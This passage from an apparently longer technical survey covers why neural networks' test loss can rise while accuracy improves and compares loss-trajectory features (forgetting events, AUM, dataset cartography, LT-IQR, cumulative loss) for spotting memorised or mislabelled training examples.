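Soudry and colleagues extended their theorem to several classes with softmax cross-entropy. For deep networks, they proved it only when training changes a single layer of weights and the network's units have stopped switching on and off. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) covers networks in which every layer is trained, provided they are homogeneous. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a factor r multiplies its output by r^M for some fixed M. In a plain network without bias terms, M is the number of layers.

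Many modern networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and break this rule. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* that margins also grow in networks that are only nearly homogeneous, including many with residual connections. The length of the weight vector grows like (ln t)^(1/M). Since the output scales with the M-th power of that length, the margins again grow like ln t, and the training loss falls slightly faster than 1/t when M is greater than 1. The proof is for two classes and the loss exp(−m), which cross-entropy approaches at large margins. It applies only after the training loss has dropped below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from being homogeneous.

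These theorems describe very long training without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. This penalty gives the objective a finite minimum, so the margins cannot grow forever. The optimiser also matters, since Soudry and colleagues found that, on a small example, Adam separated the data but did not approach the widest-gap direction. None of the theorems gives the epoch at which a real network's test loss will start to rise.

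Their results with a convolutional network are nevertheless much like what the linear theory predicts. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

| Epoch | Length of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
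| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. If the correctly classified images contributed almost nothing to the final loss, the average loss on a misclassified image was about 1.18 / 0.089 = 13.3, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class. The results agree only roughly with the theory, because the training loss fell by a factor of about 3,300 between epochs 50 and 4,000, where a 1/t law would give 80.

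### Which test images drive the rise

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also saw test loss rise while test error fell, in a more conventional training run. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epoch 250. Test loss and test error dropped immediately. The loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the error fell from 29% to 27%.

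Guo and colleagues mainly studied calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Their deep network's average confidence was well above its accuracy. They explain that once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. They also found that stronger weight decay kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy, as one would expect if large weights caused the overconfidence. They describe the network as gaining accuracy while its probabilities got worse, but their run does not show that better accuracy requires worse probabilities. Rescaling the confidence after training corrected most of the miscalibration on most of their datasets.

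In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. After each epoch, they averaged the test loss separately over correctly and incorrectly classified images. The overall test loss rose markedly from epoch 150, when the learning rate first dropped. The average loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The network's predictions became more concentrated on a single class in both groups, so it grew more confident in its wrong answers on the misclassified images.

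They then tested the explanation by changing the loss. Focal loss multiplies an example's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the label and γ is a constant. With γ = 2, the gradient from an example is about 3% of the cross-entropy gradient at p = 0.9, but about 16% larger than it at p = 0.2. Examples that the network already fits confidently therefore do much less to enlarge the weights. In networks trained this way, the test loss stayed low and the loss on misclassified test images rose far less. The last layer's weights were larger than those of the cross-entropy network at first, but became smaller between epochs 150 and 250. This is better evidence than the curves alone, because weakening the supposed cause also reduced the effect.

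Language models can show a similar pattern. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model to predict the next token, passing over the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its loss on held-out text began to rise, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept improving. The loss on the right answers rose, but the loss on the wrong answers rose more. This can happen because a language model can shift probability from all the listed answers to other text. An image classifier cannot fail in quite this way, because it divides probability only among its classes.

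Overconfidence can still do harm that accuracy does not measure. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 mathematics problems with cross-entropy. Between the first and fourth epochs, the share of test problems it solved with one sampled answer rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the share for which at least one of about 4,000 sampled answers was right fell from 82.5% to 63.0%. The model had come to assign such high probability to its top answers, many of them wrong, that it rarely produced any others.

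### New errors from false labels

Fitting false labels raises test loss in a different way. If the network has memorised a training image of a frog as a truck, it may also classify a similar test frog as a truck. It used to classify that test image correctly, so accuracy falls as loss rises.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, tracked the losses on correctly and falsely labelled images separately. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a false label and trained fully connected networks of three sizes with a very low learning rate, which stretched the process over at least 100,000 epochs. In the largest network, only the losses on correctly labelled images fell during the first 100 epochs. From then until about epoch 7,000, the network also fitted the false labels, and the test loss rose. The timing suggests that fitting the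 false labels caused most of the rise, though the network's growing confidence in its predictions may have contributed.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) combined both causes in a theoretical analysis, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They studied a linear classifier with at least as many dimensions as training examples. The labels are partly random, so even the best possible classifier makes some errors, and the best level of confidence is finite. They proved that if gradient descent stops at the right time, its test loss approaches the lowest achievable value as the training set grows, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If it runs to convergence, its test loss is infinite and its calibration error does not vanish.

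Test error also gets worse in this setting. For a broad class of such problems, any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible test error, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, test loss and test error both grew once the classifier began to fit all the training labels. The theorem proves that a good stopping point exists but gives no rule for finding it in practice, because it depends on the true weights, which are unknown.

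### Telling the two causes apart

The obvious first step is to plot test error next to test loss. If the loss rises while the error stays level or falls, growing confidence is the more likely cause. If both rise, the network is making new errors. But the network can also make new errors while the error rate stays level, for example if fifty test images go from right to wrong while fifty others go from wrong to right.

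Splitting the loss by correctness, as Mukhoti and colleagues did, shows whether the increase comes from misclassified images. It does not show whether those errors are old or new, because the method sorts the images again after every epoch. The average loss of the misclassified images can also rise because the network has corrected only its mildest errors. It is cleaner to keep the groups fixed, for example by following the test images that the network misclassified at the epoch of lowest test loss. If their losses account for the later increase, the cause is the network's growing confidence in its wrong answers. If the increase comes from images that were classified correctly at that epoch, the network has learned something harmful.

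Plotting the loss after temperature scaling removes the effect of overall confidence. The method, as Guo and colleagues define it, divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. This leaves the predicted classes unchanged. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to compare models that differ in overall confidence. To diagnose a training run, one would choose T again for every epoch, using images outside the test set.

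In the example with ten test points, temperature scaling undoes the factor c, so fitting T to those points gives a scaled loss of 0.214 in all four rows. If one of the nine correct points moves to a margin of −1, as it might after the network memorises a false label nearby, accuracy drops to 80% and the lowest loss that any temperature can reach rises to 0.361.

| Plot | Growing confidence in old errors | New errors from false labels |
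|---|---|---|
| Test error | Level or falling | Rising |
| Loss on test images that were wrong at the lowest test loss | Rising | May also rise |
| Loss on test images that were right at that point | Mostly falling | Rising for those that turn wrong |
| Test loss after temperature scaling | Roughly level or falling | Rising |

Temperature scaling uses one temperature for every image, so it cannot correct confidence that has grown faster for some kinds of image than for others. The scaled loss can then rise gradually without any new errors. Much of the miscalibration may still come from the overall scale of the logits. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) analyses a model whose calibration is worst when it is only just able to fit its training set, and temperature scaling removes this peak in miscalibration.

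### When the test curve turns down again

A rise in test error is sometimes temporary. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% false labels for up to 4,000 epochs. In sufficiently wide networks, test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting the whole training set, and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. In networks of medium width, which could only just fit the training data, test error fell and then rose but did not recover. In very narrow networks, it fell throughout. Confidence cannot explain the peak, because test error, unlike loss, depends only on which class the network predicts.

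Nakkiran and colleagues relate the peak to what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training increases this number, and they expect the peak when it is close to the size of the training set. At that point, they suggest, there is effectively only one way for the network to fit the data, and forcing it to fit the false labels disrupts the rest of the fit. When the network has capacity to spare, many solutions fit the data, and training can find one that fits the false labels with less disruption. They present this as an intuition, supported by proofs for linear models, and their definition does not specify how close to perfect the fit must be.

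False labels matter for epoch-wise double descent. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports tests on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 10% false labels, averaged over ten runs per setting. Below 2.5%, the effect did not appear at any network width, so someone training on carefully labelled images may never see it. At 10% it was strong, but only in wide networks. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, with 10% false labels, the final error could be lower than the first minimum, in which case early stopping would have given a worse classifier.

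Test loss can fall a second time while the network still fits the false labels. In the experiment by Kubo and colleagues, the largest network's test loss fell after epoch 7,000, although the network already fitted the false labels well and went on to fit them better. For each class, such as frogs, they compared the network's average internal response to correctly labelled images with its average response to mislabelled ones. The two responses became less alike as training continued, especially in the layers near the output. Correctly classified test images produced responses close to those produced by correctly labelled training images. This separation would let the network apply its memorised exceptions to a few images without affecting its predictions for the rest.

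It cannot be the full explanation, because the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well and had no second descent. Both smaller networks also eventually fit the false labels as closely as the largest one did.

Grokking is a more extreme delay between fitting the training set and generalising. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. The network reached nearly perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other equations stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. The validation loss rose from step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

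Growing confidence is a natural explanation for that rise in test loss. With 97 possible answers and accuracy near chance, about 99% of predictions are wrong, so greater confidence raises the loss on almost every test example. Accuracy is already so low that it can hardly fall. The loss later drops because the network has found the rule behind the equations. Until accuracy begins to rise, the loss curve looks the same as that of a network that will never find the rule.

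Power and colleagues saw this behaviour mainly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. In a related task, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Weight decay helped more than any other change they tried. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others, although the network in the division experiment eventually generalised without it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the size of the weights. As the weights grow, training loss typically drops and then stays low, while test loss drops and then rises again. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training set long before it generalises. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules,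 where it does not normally appear.

### Holding the training loss above zero

If the test loss rises because training keeps shrinking losses that are already small, then preventing this should keep the test loss down, even if the network still fits every label. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, tried it with a method they call flooding. They replaced the average training loss J with

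|J − b| + b

where b is a small positive number, the flood level. While J is above b, training proceeds as usual. When J falls below b, the gradient changes sign and the next step raises the loss. In practice the rule applies to each batch, so with b = 0.05 a batch with an average loss of 0.03 pushes the weights the opposite way. The training loss then hovers around b for the rest of the run.

In most of the benchmark settings, flooding lowered the test loss, which often fell a second time within a few hundred epochs. At the flood level that gave the best validation accuracy, many of the networks still classified every training image correctly. Fitting all the labels was therefore not enough to produce the usual rise in test loss. Driving the training loss further towards zero contributed to the rise, as the margin argument predicts.

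Flooding changes more than confidence. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation and a falling learning rate, it raised accuracy from 88.05% to 89.61%, which rescaling confidence alone could not do. Without those two additions, accuracy barely changed, from 75.38% to 75.31%. Ishida and colleagues suggest that the back-and-forth steps let the weights drift into regions where small changes to them affect the loss less, and they measured a flatter test loss after flooding.

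Flooding may also have reduced memorisation in the small artificial datasets with many false labels. With 10% of the labels in a two-class problem flipped, the idealised network described earlier, which memorises nothing, has an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. The best flood levels averaged between 0.24 and 0.32 across three such datasets, so the network could keep its training loss at the flood level without memorising many of the flipped labels. Test accuracy rose by five to seven points. The benchmark images with their original labels, where the flood level b was at most 0.10, are therefore better evidence that very small training losses can raise the test loss by themselves.

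## Which features are taken from a loss trajectory, and what does each one measure?

Trajectories of 100 losses are awkward to compare, so most methods reduce each one to a single number, called a feature, and rank the training examples by that number. Each feature keeps only part of the information in the trajectory, so two examples can have the same value for one feature and very different values for another.

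The table gives invented losses for four examples in a ten-class problem, followed by features calculated from them. By epoch 8 the network has fitted the first three examples closely, while the loss on the fourth has levelled off at about 0.8.

| Invented illustration | Typical | Rare | Mislabelled | Never fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after epoch 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Epoch 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
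| Epoch 3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Epoch 4 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Epoch 5 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Epoch 6 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Epoch 7 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Epoch 8 (final loss) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Fall from epoch 2 to epoch 8 | 0.59 | 2.45 | 3.45 | 0.60 |
| That fall as a share of the loss at epoch 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Sum of losses | 3.31 | 10.35 | 18.45 | 9.40 |
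| Mean label probability | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation of label probability | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Average margin (AUM), possible values | 2.1 to 4.3 | −0.4 to 1.8 | −1.6 to 0.6 | −0.8 to 1.4 |
| Epoch from which every prediction must be correct | 2 | 6 | 7 | none |
| 75% quantile minus 25% quantile of the losses | 0.27 | 1.90 | 2.68 | 0.38 |

In the formulas below, L(t) is the loss after epoch t, T is the number of epochs, and p(t) = exp(−L(t)) is the probability of the example's label.

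### Final loss and the fall in loss

The final loss, L(T), measures only how well the network fits an example at the last epoch. It is 0.05 for both the rare and the mislabelled example, so it does not distinguish them, and it is nearly the same for the typical one. Only the example that the network failed to fit has a clearly different final loss.

The fall in loss, L(s) − L(T), also uses an early epoch s. Pollock and colleagues choose s to be an epoch by which the network has learned something general but memorised little. In their 100-epoch runs, they used epoch 11, when the average test loss had fallen by about 75% and the gap between training and test loss was only about 2%. If s is epoch 2, the fall is larger for the rare example than for the typical one. But it is almost the same for the typical example, whose loss was already low at epoch 2, and the one never fitted, whose loss stayed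 high.

Pollock and colleagues also tried dividing the fall by the early loss. This gives nearly the same value for the typical, rare and mislabelled examples, because the loss fell by about 98% in each case, whether the early loss was 0.6 or 3.5. Both versions rely on the losses at two single epochs, which are noisy. In tests against membership inference, both versions did little better than the final loss, and Pollock and colleagues attribute this to the noise. They also define a smoothed version, which averages the loss over several epochs around each of the two points.

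### Sums and running averages

The cumulative sample loss is L(1) + … + L(T). *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) divides this by T, which leaves the ranking unchanged if every example has the same number of epochs. The sum is far less sensitive than the fall to noise in any one epoch, but it doesn't record when the loss was high. For the rare example, 8.8 of the total of 10.35 comes from the first four epochs. The example the network never fitted has a similar total, 9.40, because its loss stays moderate throughout. The sum therefore hardly separates an example the network memorised from one it failed to fit.

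Do and colleagues give a general formula for features of this type:

feature = (1/T) · [φ(1) + … + φ(T)]

where φ(t) is anything measured on the example after epoch t. Choosing the loss gives the mean loss, and choosing the margin gives AUM. They themselves use the label's probability, the highest probability of any class, the entropy of the prediction, and whether the prediction is correct. None of these averages depends on the order of the epochs. If the network fitted an example at first and lost it later, the averages would be the same as for the reversed trajectory.

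In 2020, Zhou, Wang and Bilmes proposed a running average that does depend on order, which they call dynamic instance hardness. Each time the network trains on an example, its hardness r changes to

r ← γ·a + (1 − γ)·r

Here a is the latest measurement and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With a constant γ, a measurement from k updates ago has weight γ(1 − γ)^k, so recent measurements count most. The measurement can be the loss, the size of the change in loss since the last step, or a "flip", which is 1 if the prediction has just changed between correct and incorrect and 0 otherwise.

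Zhou and colleagues found that single loss values were too noisy to show how well a network was learning an example, so they used a running average of each example's loss. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, with a learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell. The running averages from early epochs were enough to identify which examples would be hard later. They then trained networks more often on the hard examples. In the best variants, test accuracy rose from 96.18% to 97.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.64% to 82.23% on CIFAR-100. On data with many false labels, choosing examples this way would probably select the mislabelled ones for extra training.

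Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, used such scores for sampling and found no benefit. They fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on retinal scans and photographs of birds, training more on examples that the network tended to forget. None of 48 comparisons with uniform sampling showed a significant difference in either direction. But with three runs per condition, they could detect only differences of about four percentage points or more, which is larger than the gains that Zhou and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

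### The mean and spread of the label's probability

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, average the label's probability instead of its loss. They call this average confidence, and they call the standard deviation of the same probabilities variability:

confidence = (1/T) · [p(1) + … + p(T)]

variability = √( (1/T) · Σ (p(t) − confidence)² )

Mean probability gives very large losses less weight than the sum of losses does, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Losses of 2.3 and 4.2 differ by 1.9, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.100 and 0.015, differ by only 0.085. This is why, in the table, the rare example looks slightly harder by the sum of losses than the example never fitted, but easier by mean probability.

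Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, as a classifier on four language datasets and plotted each example's confidence and variability. Most examples had high confidence and low variability, and they called these easy to learn. They called a smaller group with low confidence and low variability hard to learn, and examples with high variability ambiguous.

To test what each group contributes, the model was retrained on a third of WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense. Trained on the most ambiguous third, it scored 78.7% on held-out questions and 87.6% on a separate set of similar puzzles. It scored 79.7% and 86.0% with the full training set, and 73.3% and 85.6% with a random third. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% did no better than chance, but it learned once easy examples replaced a tenth of that subset.

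They also flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved to lower confidence, and some became more variable. A linear classifier using only confidence distinguished flipped from unflipped examples with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 100%, compared with 70% using only variability. The test was easy because they had chosen the examples to flip from the easy group.

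The researchers applied the classifier to the original labels, and two of them relabelled a sample of the results without seeing those labels. They judged 67% of the suspected errors in WinoGrande to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the other examples. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. Because these figures include ambiguous examples, they do not show how many of the suspected labels were wrong.

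An example's place on such a map also depends on how long training lasts. Over the first five epochs in the table, the mislabelled example has a confidence of 0.04 and a variability of 0.03, so it counts as hard to learn. Over all eight epochs, the values are 0.29 and 0.36, and it counts as ambiguous, because the network has memorised its label by then. Even the typical example has a variability of 0.29, because its probability is still rising from its starting value for much of this short run.

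### Learning times and forgetting events

Some features use only whether the prediction was correct. One is learning time, which can mean the first epoch with a correct prediction. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) instead uses the first training step after which the prediction stays correct, and reports a moderate correlation between this learning time and the memorisation score. The two definitions give different values when a network learns an example, forgets it and learns it again.

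Another feature is the number of epochs in which the model classifies an example correctly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists this count as "cumulative binary training loss", but its formula adds 1 for every correct prediction, so easy examples score high, whereas a loss would be low for them.

Losses alone are often not enough to compute these features. With ten classes, a loss between 0.693 and 2.303 is compatible with either a correct or a wrong prediction, as the bounds on the margin showed. The example that was never fitted stays in that range for all eight epochs, so the model could have classified it correctly in every epoch or in none, with anywhere from zero to four forgetting events.

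A forgetting event is a change from a correct prediction to an incorrect one. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, introduced this count for ordinary training on a single dataset:

forgetting events = number of times t at which the prediction is correct at t − 1 and wrong at t

Checking every example after every update would have taken too much computation, so they checked each one only when it appeared in a training batch. Their counts of forgetting are therefore lower bounds. They called an example unforgettable if the network learned it at some point and never misclassified it again. For ranking, they treated examples that the network never learned as if it had forgotten them infinitely often.

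Toneva and colleagues found that 91.7% of MNIST training images were unforgettable in all five runs, compared with 31.3% of CIFAR-10 training images. When they scrambled the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, which makes the digits harder for a convolutional network, the share fell to 75.3%. They also tested whether forgetting could happen by chance, by replacing the real updates with randomly shuffled ones. The network then forgot examples at most twice, and usually less than once.

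They then ranked the CIFAR-10 images by number of forgetting events and retrained without the least forgotten ones. Removing 30% of the images this way left test accuracy about the same, whereas removing images at random lowered it quickly. In a separate test, they removed 5,000 images at a time. Accuracy generally dropped more when the removed images had been forgotten more often, but the drop was smaller again for the most forgotten images. They suggest that some of these were outliers or had wrong labels.

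When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were changed at random, the mislabelled images were among the most forgotten, and none was unforgettable. Images with more forgetting events also tended to be learned later, with a rank correlation of 0.56 between the number of events and the time of the first correct prediction. But an image that a network misclassifies for 90 epochs and then gets right for the rest of training has no forgetting events, just like a typical image learned in the first epoch.

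Zhou and colleagues count flips, which are changes in either direction between right and wrong predictions. If an example starts out wrong and ends up right, its flip count is twice its number of forgetting events, plus one. Neither count measures how long the network remained wrong, so Daga and Ramu also record the retention rate, the share of epochs after the first correct prediction in which the network is correct. In their fine-tuned networks, at most 0.8% of examples showed a steady decline in retention after the network had learned them. When the network forgot an example, its prediction usually switched back and forth between right and wrong, which a fitted decay curve cannot represent.

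### Margins, and one very large loss

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average an example's margin m(t) over training:

AUM = (1/T) · [m(1) + … + m(T)]

Pleiss and colleagues expect a mislabelled image to have a negative average margin, because updates from correctly labelled images outweigh its own for most of training. They stop measuring at the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, before the network memorises many of the false labels.

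A negative AUM does not prove that an example is mislabelled. On CIFAR-100 with 40% false labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had a negative AUM. To set a better threshold, Pleiss and colleagues add deliberately mislabelled examples.

With K classes, the loss determines the margin only to within ln(K − 1), which is about 2.2 for ten classes, so the table gives a range for AUM. For the rare, mislabelled and never-fitted examples, the losses do not determine whether AUM is positive or negative. Computing AUM exactly requires saving the logits, or at least the margins.

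An example's summed loss and its average margin respond differently to one very bad epoch. In a two-class problem with eight epochs, suppose example A has a margin (the logit of its labelled class minus the other logit) of −20 at one epoch and +10 at the other seven, while example B has a margin of −2.5 throughout. Their summed cross-entropy losses are similar, about 20.0 for A and 20.6 for B, but their average margins are +6.25 and −2.5.

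| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| AUM | 6.25 | −2.5 |
| Mean label probability | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 75% quantile minus 25% quantile of the losses | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the margin m is strongly negative, the loss is almost exactly −m, so A's bad epoch adds 20 to its total loss and subtracts 20 from the sum of its margins. At a margin of +10 the loss is only 0.00005, so the seven good epochs barely change A's total loss, but they add 70 to the sum of its margins. A therefore looks well learned by AUM, even though its total loss is about as high as that of an example the network never got right.

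AUM is still sensitive to outliers, since A would have scored 10 without the bad epoch. The mean probability is less sensitive, because one epoch can change it by at most 1/T. Margins also keep growing after the network has fitted an example, as the theory of gradient descent predicts, so late epochs can contribute a lot to AUM. They add almost nothing to a sum of losses once the loss is near zero.

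In less extreme cases, these averages often give similar rankings. *DynClean* (2025), which looks for wrong labels on names in text, reports that most examples with a low AUM also had low confidence.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) sums an entropy-based score over training. The score is positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it does not. As with AUM, later matches can cancel earlier mismatches. A hard but correctly labelled image should end up near zero, and a mislabelled one far below zero. This assumes the network keeps predicting something other than the false label, which it stops doing once it has memorised that label.

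### The range between two quantiles

LT-IQR, the feature proposed by Pollock and colleagues, is the distance between two quantiles of an example's losses. Their best version uses

LT-IQR = Q75(L(1), …, L(T)) − Q25(L(1), …, L(T))

where a quarter of the losses lie above Q75 and a quarter lie below Q25. The values in the table come from linear interpolation between neighbouring losses. LT-IQR is 1.90 for the rare example and 0.38 for the one never fitted, so it clearly separates two trajectories with nearly equal sums. Pollock and colleagues wanted a feature that responds to examples that are hard at first but well fitted by the end, because they expected these to be especially exposed to membership inference. Of the simple features they compared, it agreed best with LiRA.

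LT-IQR, the interquartile range of an example's losses over training, depends on how much of training the example spends at a high loss and how much at a low one. It is described as a measure of how much the loss fluctuates, but a single smooth fall can also produce a large value. Suppose that an example's loss starts at 3 and drops abruptly to near zero at some point in 100 epochs. If the drop comes after epoch 20, fewer than a quarter of the losses are high, so both quartiles are low and the range is close to zero. If it comes after epoch 80, both quartiles are high and the range is again close to zero. The range is near 3 only if the drop comes between about epoch 25 and epoch 75, as it did for the oddly coloured frog, whose loss dropped around epoch 70.

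Choosing the quantiles therefore means choosing which period of memorisation to look for. A trajectory can also lose its high score if training continues. If the rare example in the table kept a loss of 0.05 for another 92 epochs, its LT-IQR would fall from 1.90 to zero, but its sum of losses would still be higher than the typical example's.

### Using the whole sequence

*Learning from Training Dynamics* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the hand-made feature with a second network. This network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time, and it uses the raw record of an example's training to predict whether the example's label is wrong. It can use the order of events, the height of a peak and the speed of a fall together. Jia and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods on several datasets without further adaptation.

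A learned detector, such as an LSTM, needs training examples whose labels are known to be right or wrong. It learns the patterns those errors produce, and the errors in another dataset may produce different ones. An LSTM's score is also harder to interpret than a sum or a count.

### The same feature at different times

How well a feature works depends on which epochs it covers. In their MNIST experiments, Baygorrea and Gomes used the mean loss to rank images by how likely their labels were to be false. The mean over the first 10 epochs had an AUROC of 0.999 with 20% false labels and 0.977 with 80%. The mean over the first 50 epochs had an AUROC of 0.998 with 20% false labels, but 0.722 with 80%. When 80% of labels are false, even a correct label gets little support from other images, so the network was memorising both correct and false labels during the later epochs.

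Baygorrea and Gomes also measured how much each class probability varied between epochs, a score that requires no labels. At 20% noise, its AUROC for detecting mislabelled images rose from 0.619 over 10 epochs to 0.969 over 50, because their predictions have to change before their probabilities can vary much.

Another feature, EL2N, is the norm of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label. This difference equals the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. Over the first 10 epochs, EL2N's AUROC was within 0.001 of the mean loss's AUROC in every run. Both features depend mainly on the predicted probability of the given label, so replacing one with the other adds almost no information at that stage.

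*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern among features for finding false labels. Features based on loss worked well early in training and then got worse, while those based on forgetting started poorly and improved. A network cannot forget a false label it has not yet learned, so a mislabelled example may have no forgetting events early in training, just like a typical example. A simple count of wrong predictions worked well throughout.

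### Rare or wrong?

In the table, the mislabelled example has a higher sum and a wider range than the rare one, but only because its invented losses rise higher and stay high for longer. If a correctly labelled but misleading image has the same losses as a mislabelled one, all their trajectory features will match, and an LSTM that reads those losses will give both the same output. A high score can show that the network fitted an example late or with difficulty, but not why.

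In one experiment, Toneva and colleagues gave images false labels. In another, they kept the labels correct but added strong random noise to the pixels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 images. The two experiments produced similar distributions of forgetting events. An image can conflict with what the network learns from the rest of the data either because its pixels are noisy or because its label is wrong.

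Daga and Ramu likewise note that counts of forgetting events do not distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. They cite work by Maini and colleagues that separates the two by training on a second portion of the data, which adds information that a single ordinary training run does not provide.

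## Does cumulative loss agree with memorisation measured by retraining?

Cumulative sample loss (CSL) agrees fairly well with Feldman's memorisation score over a whole dataset, where images with a high CSL usually also have a high memorisation score. The agreement is much weaker among the most memorised images. Ravikumar and colleagues, who proposed CSL, proved theorems that link it to the memorisation score, but these explain very little of the agreement.

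### From loss to learning time to memorisation

The theorems connect CSL to memorisation through learning time. A low cumulative loss implies a short learning time, and a short learning time implies little memorisation. Learning time here has nothing to do with correct predictions. It depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the pixels. If G(t) is the squared length of that gradient at training step t, an example's learning time is the smallest T for which

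[G(0) + … + G(T − 1)] / T ≤ τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. In the experiments, τ was the average of this quantity over the dataset and the training run.

Training changes the weights and leaves the pixels alone, so the proof first has to relate the two gradients. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If d is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product Wx, the chain rule gives Wᵀd as the gradient for the input and dxᵀ as the gradient for the weights. The length of dxᵀ is |d|·|x|, so for a single example

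|input gradient| ≤ |W| · |weight gradient| / |x|

Ravikumar and colleagues prove a version of this for batches. In standard theory, with a learning rate of 1/√T, the average squared weight gradient over T steps shrinks like 1/√T. The input gradient must then shrink at the same rate, even though training doesn't directly minimise it.

The theorems make four assumptions:

- The gradient changes smoothly, by at most ρ times the distance the weights move.
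- Each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, with limited variance.
- Training is stable, meaning that removing one example changes the trained network's loss on any example by at most β.
- The loss always lies between 0 and some maximum L.

Writing E for an average over examples and over the randomness of training, κ for a positive constant and ξ for an offset, the three main results are

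E[memorisation score] ≤ κ · E[learning time] + β/L

κ · E[learning time] ≤ (E[CSL] − ξ) / L

E[memorisation score] ≤ (E[CSL] + β − ξ) / L ≤ 1 + β/L

Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the fourth assumption fails for the loss used in the experiments. Ravikumar and colleagues give separate versions for cross-entropy, which set L to 1 and drop the upper limit at the end of the last line.

They call the bound non-trivial because, under an extra assumption that removes β, it lies between the memorisation score and 1. But the score is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, and an upper bound on it is useful only when it is well below 1.

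### What is left of the bound

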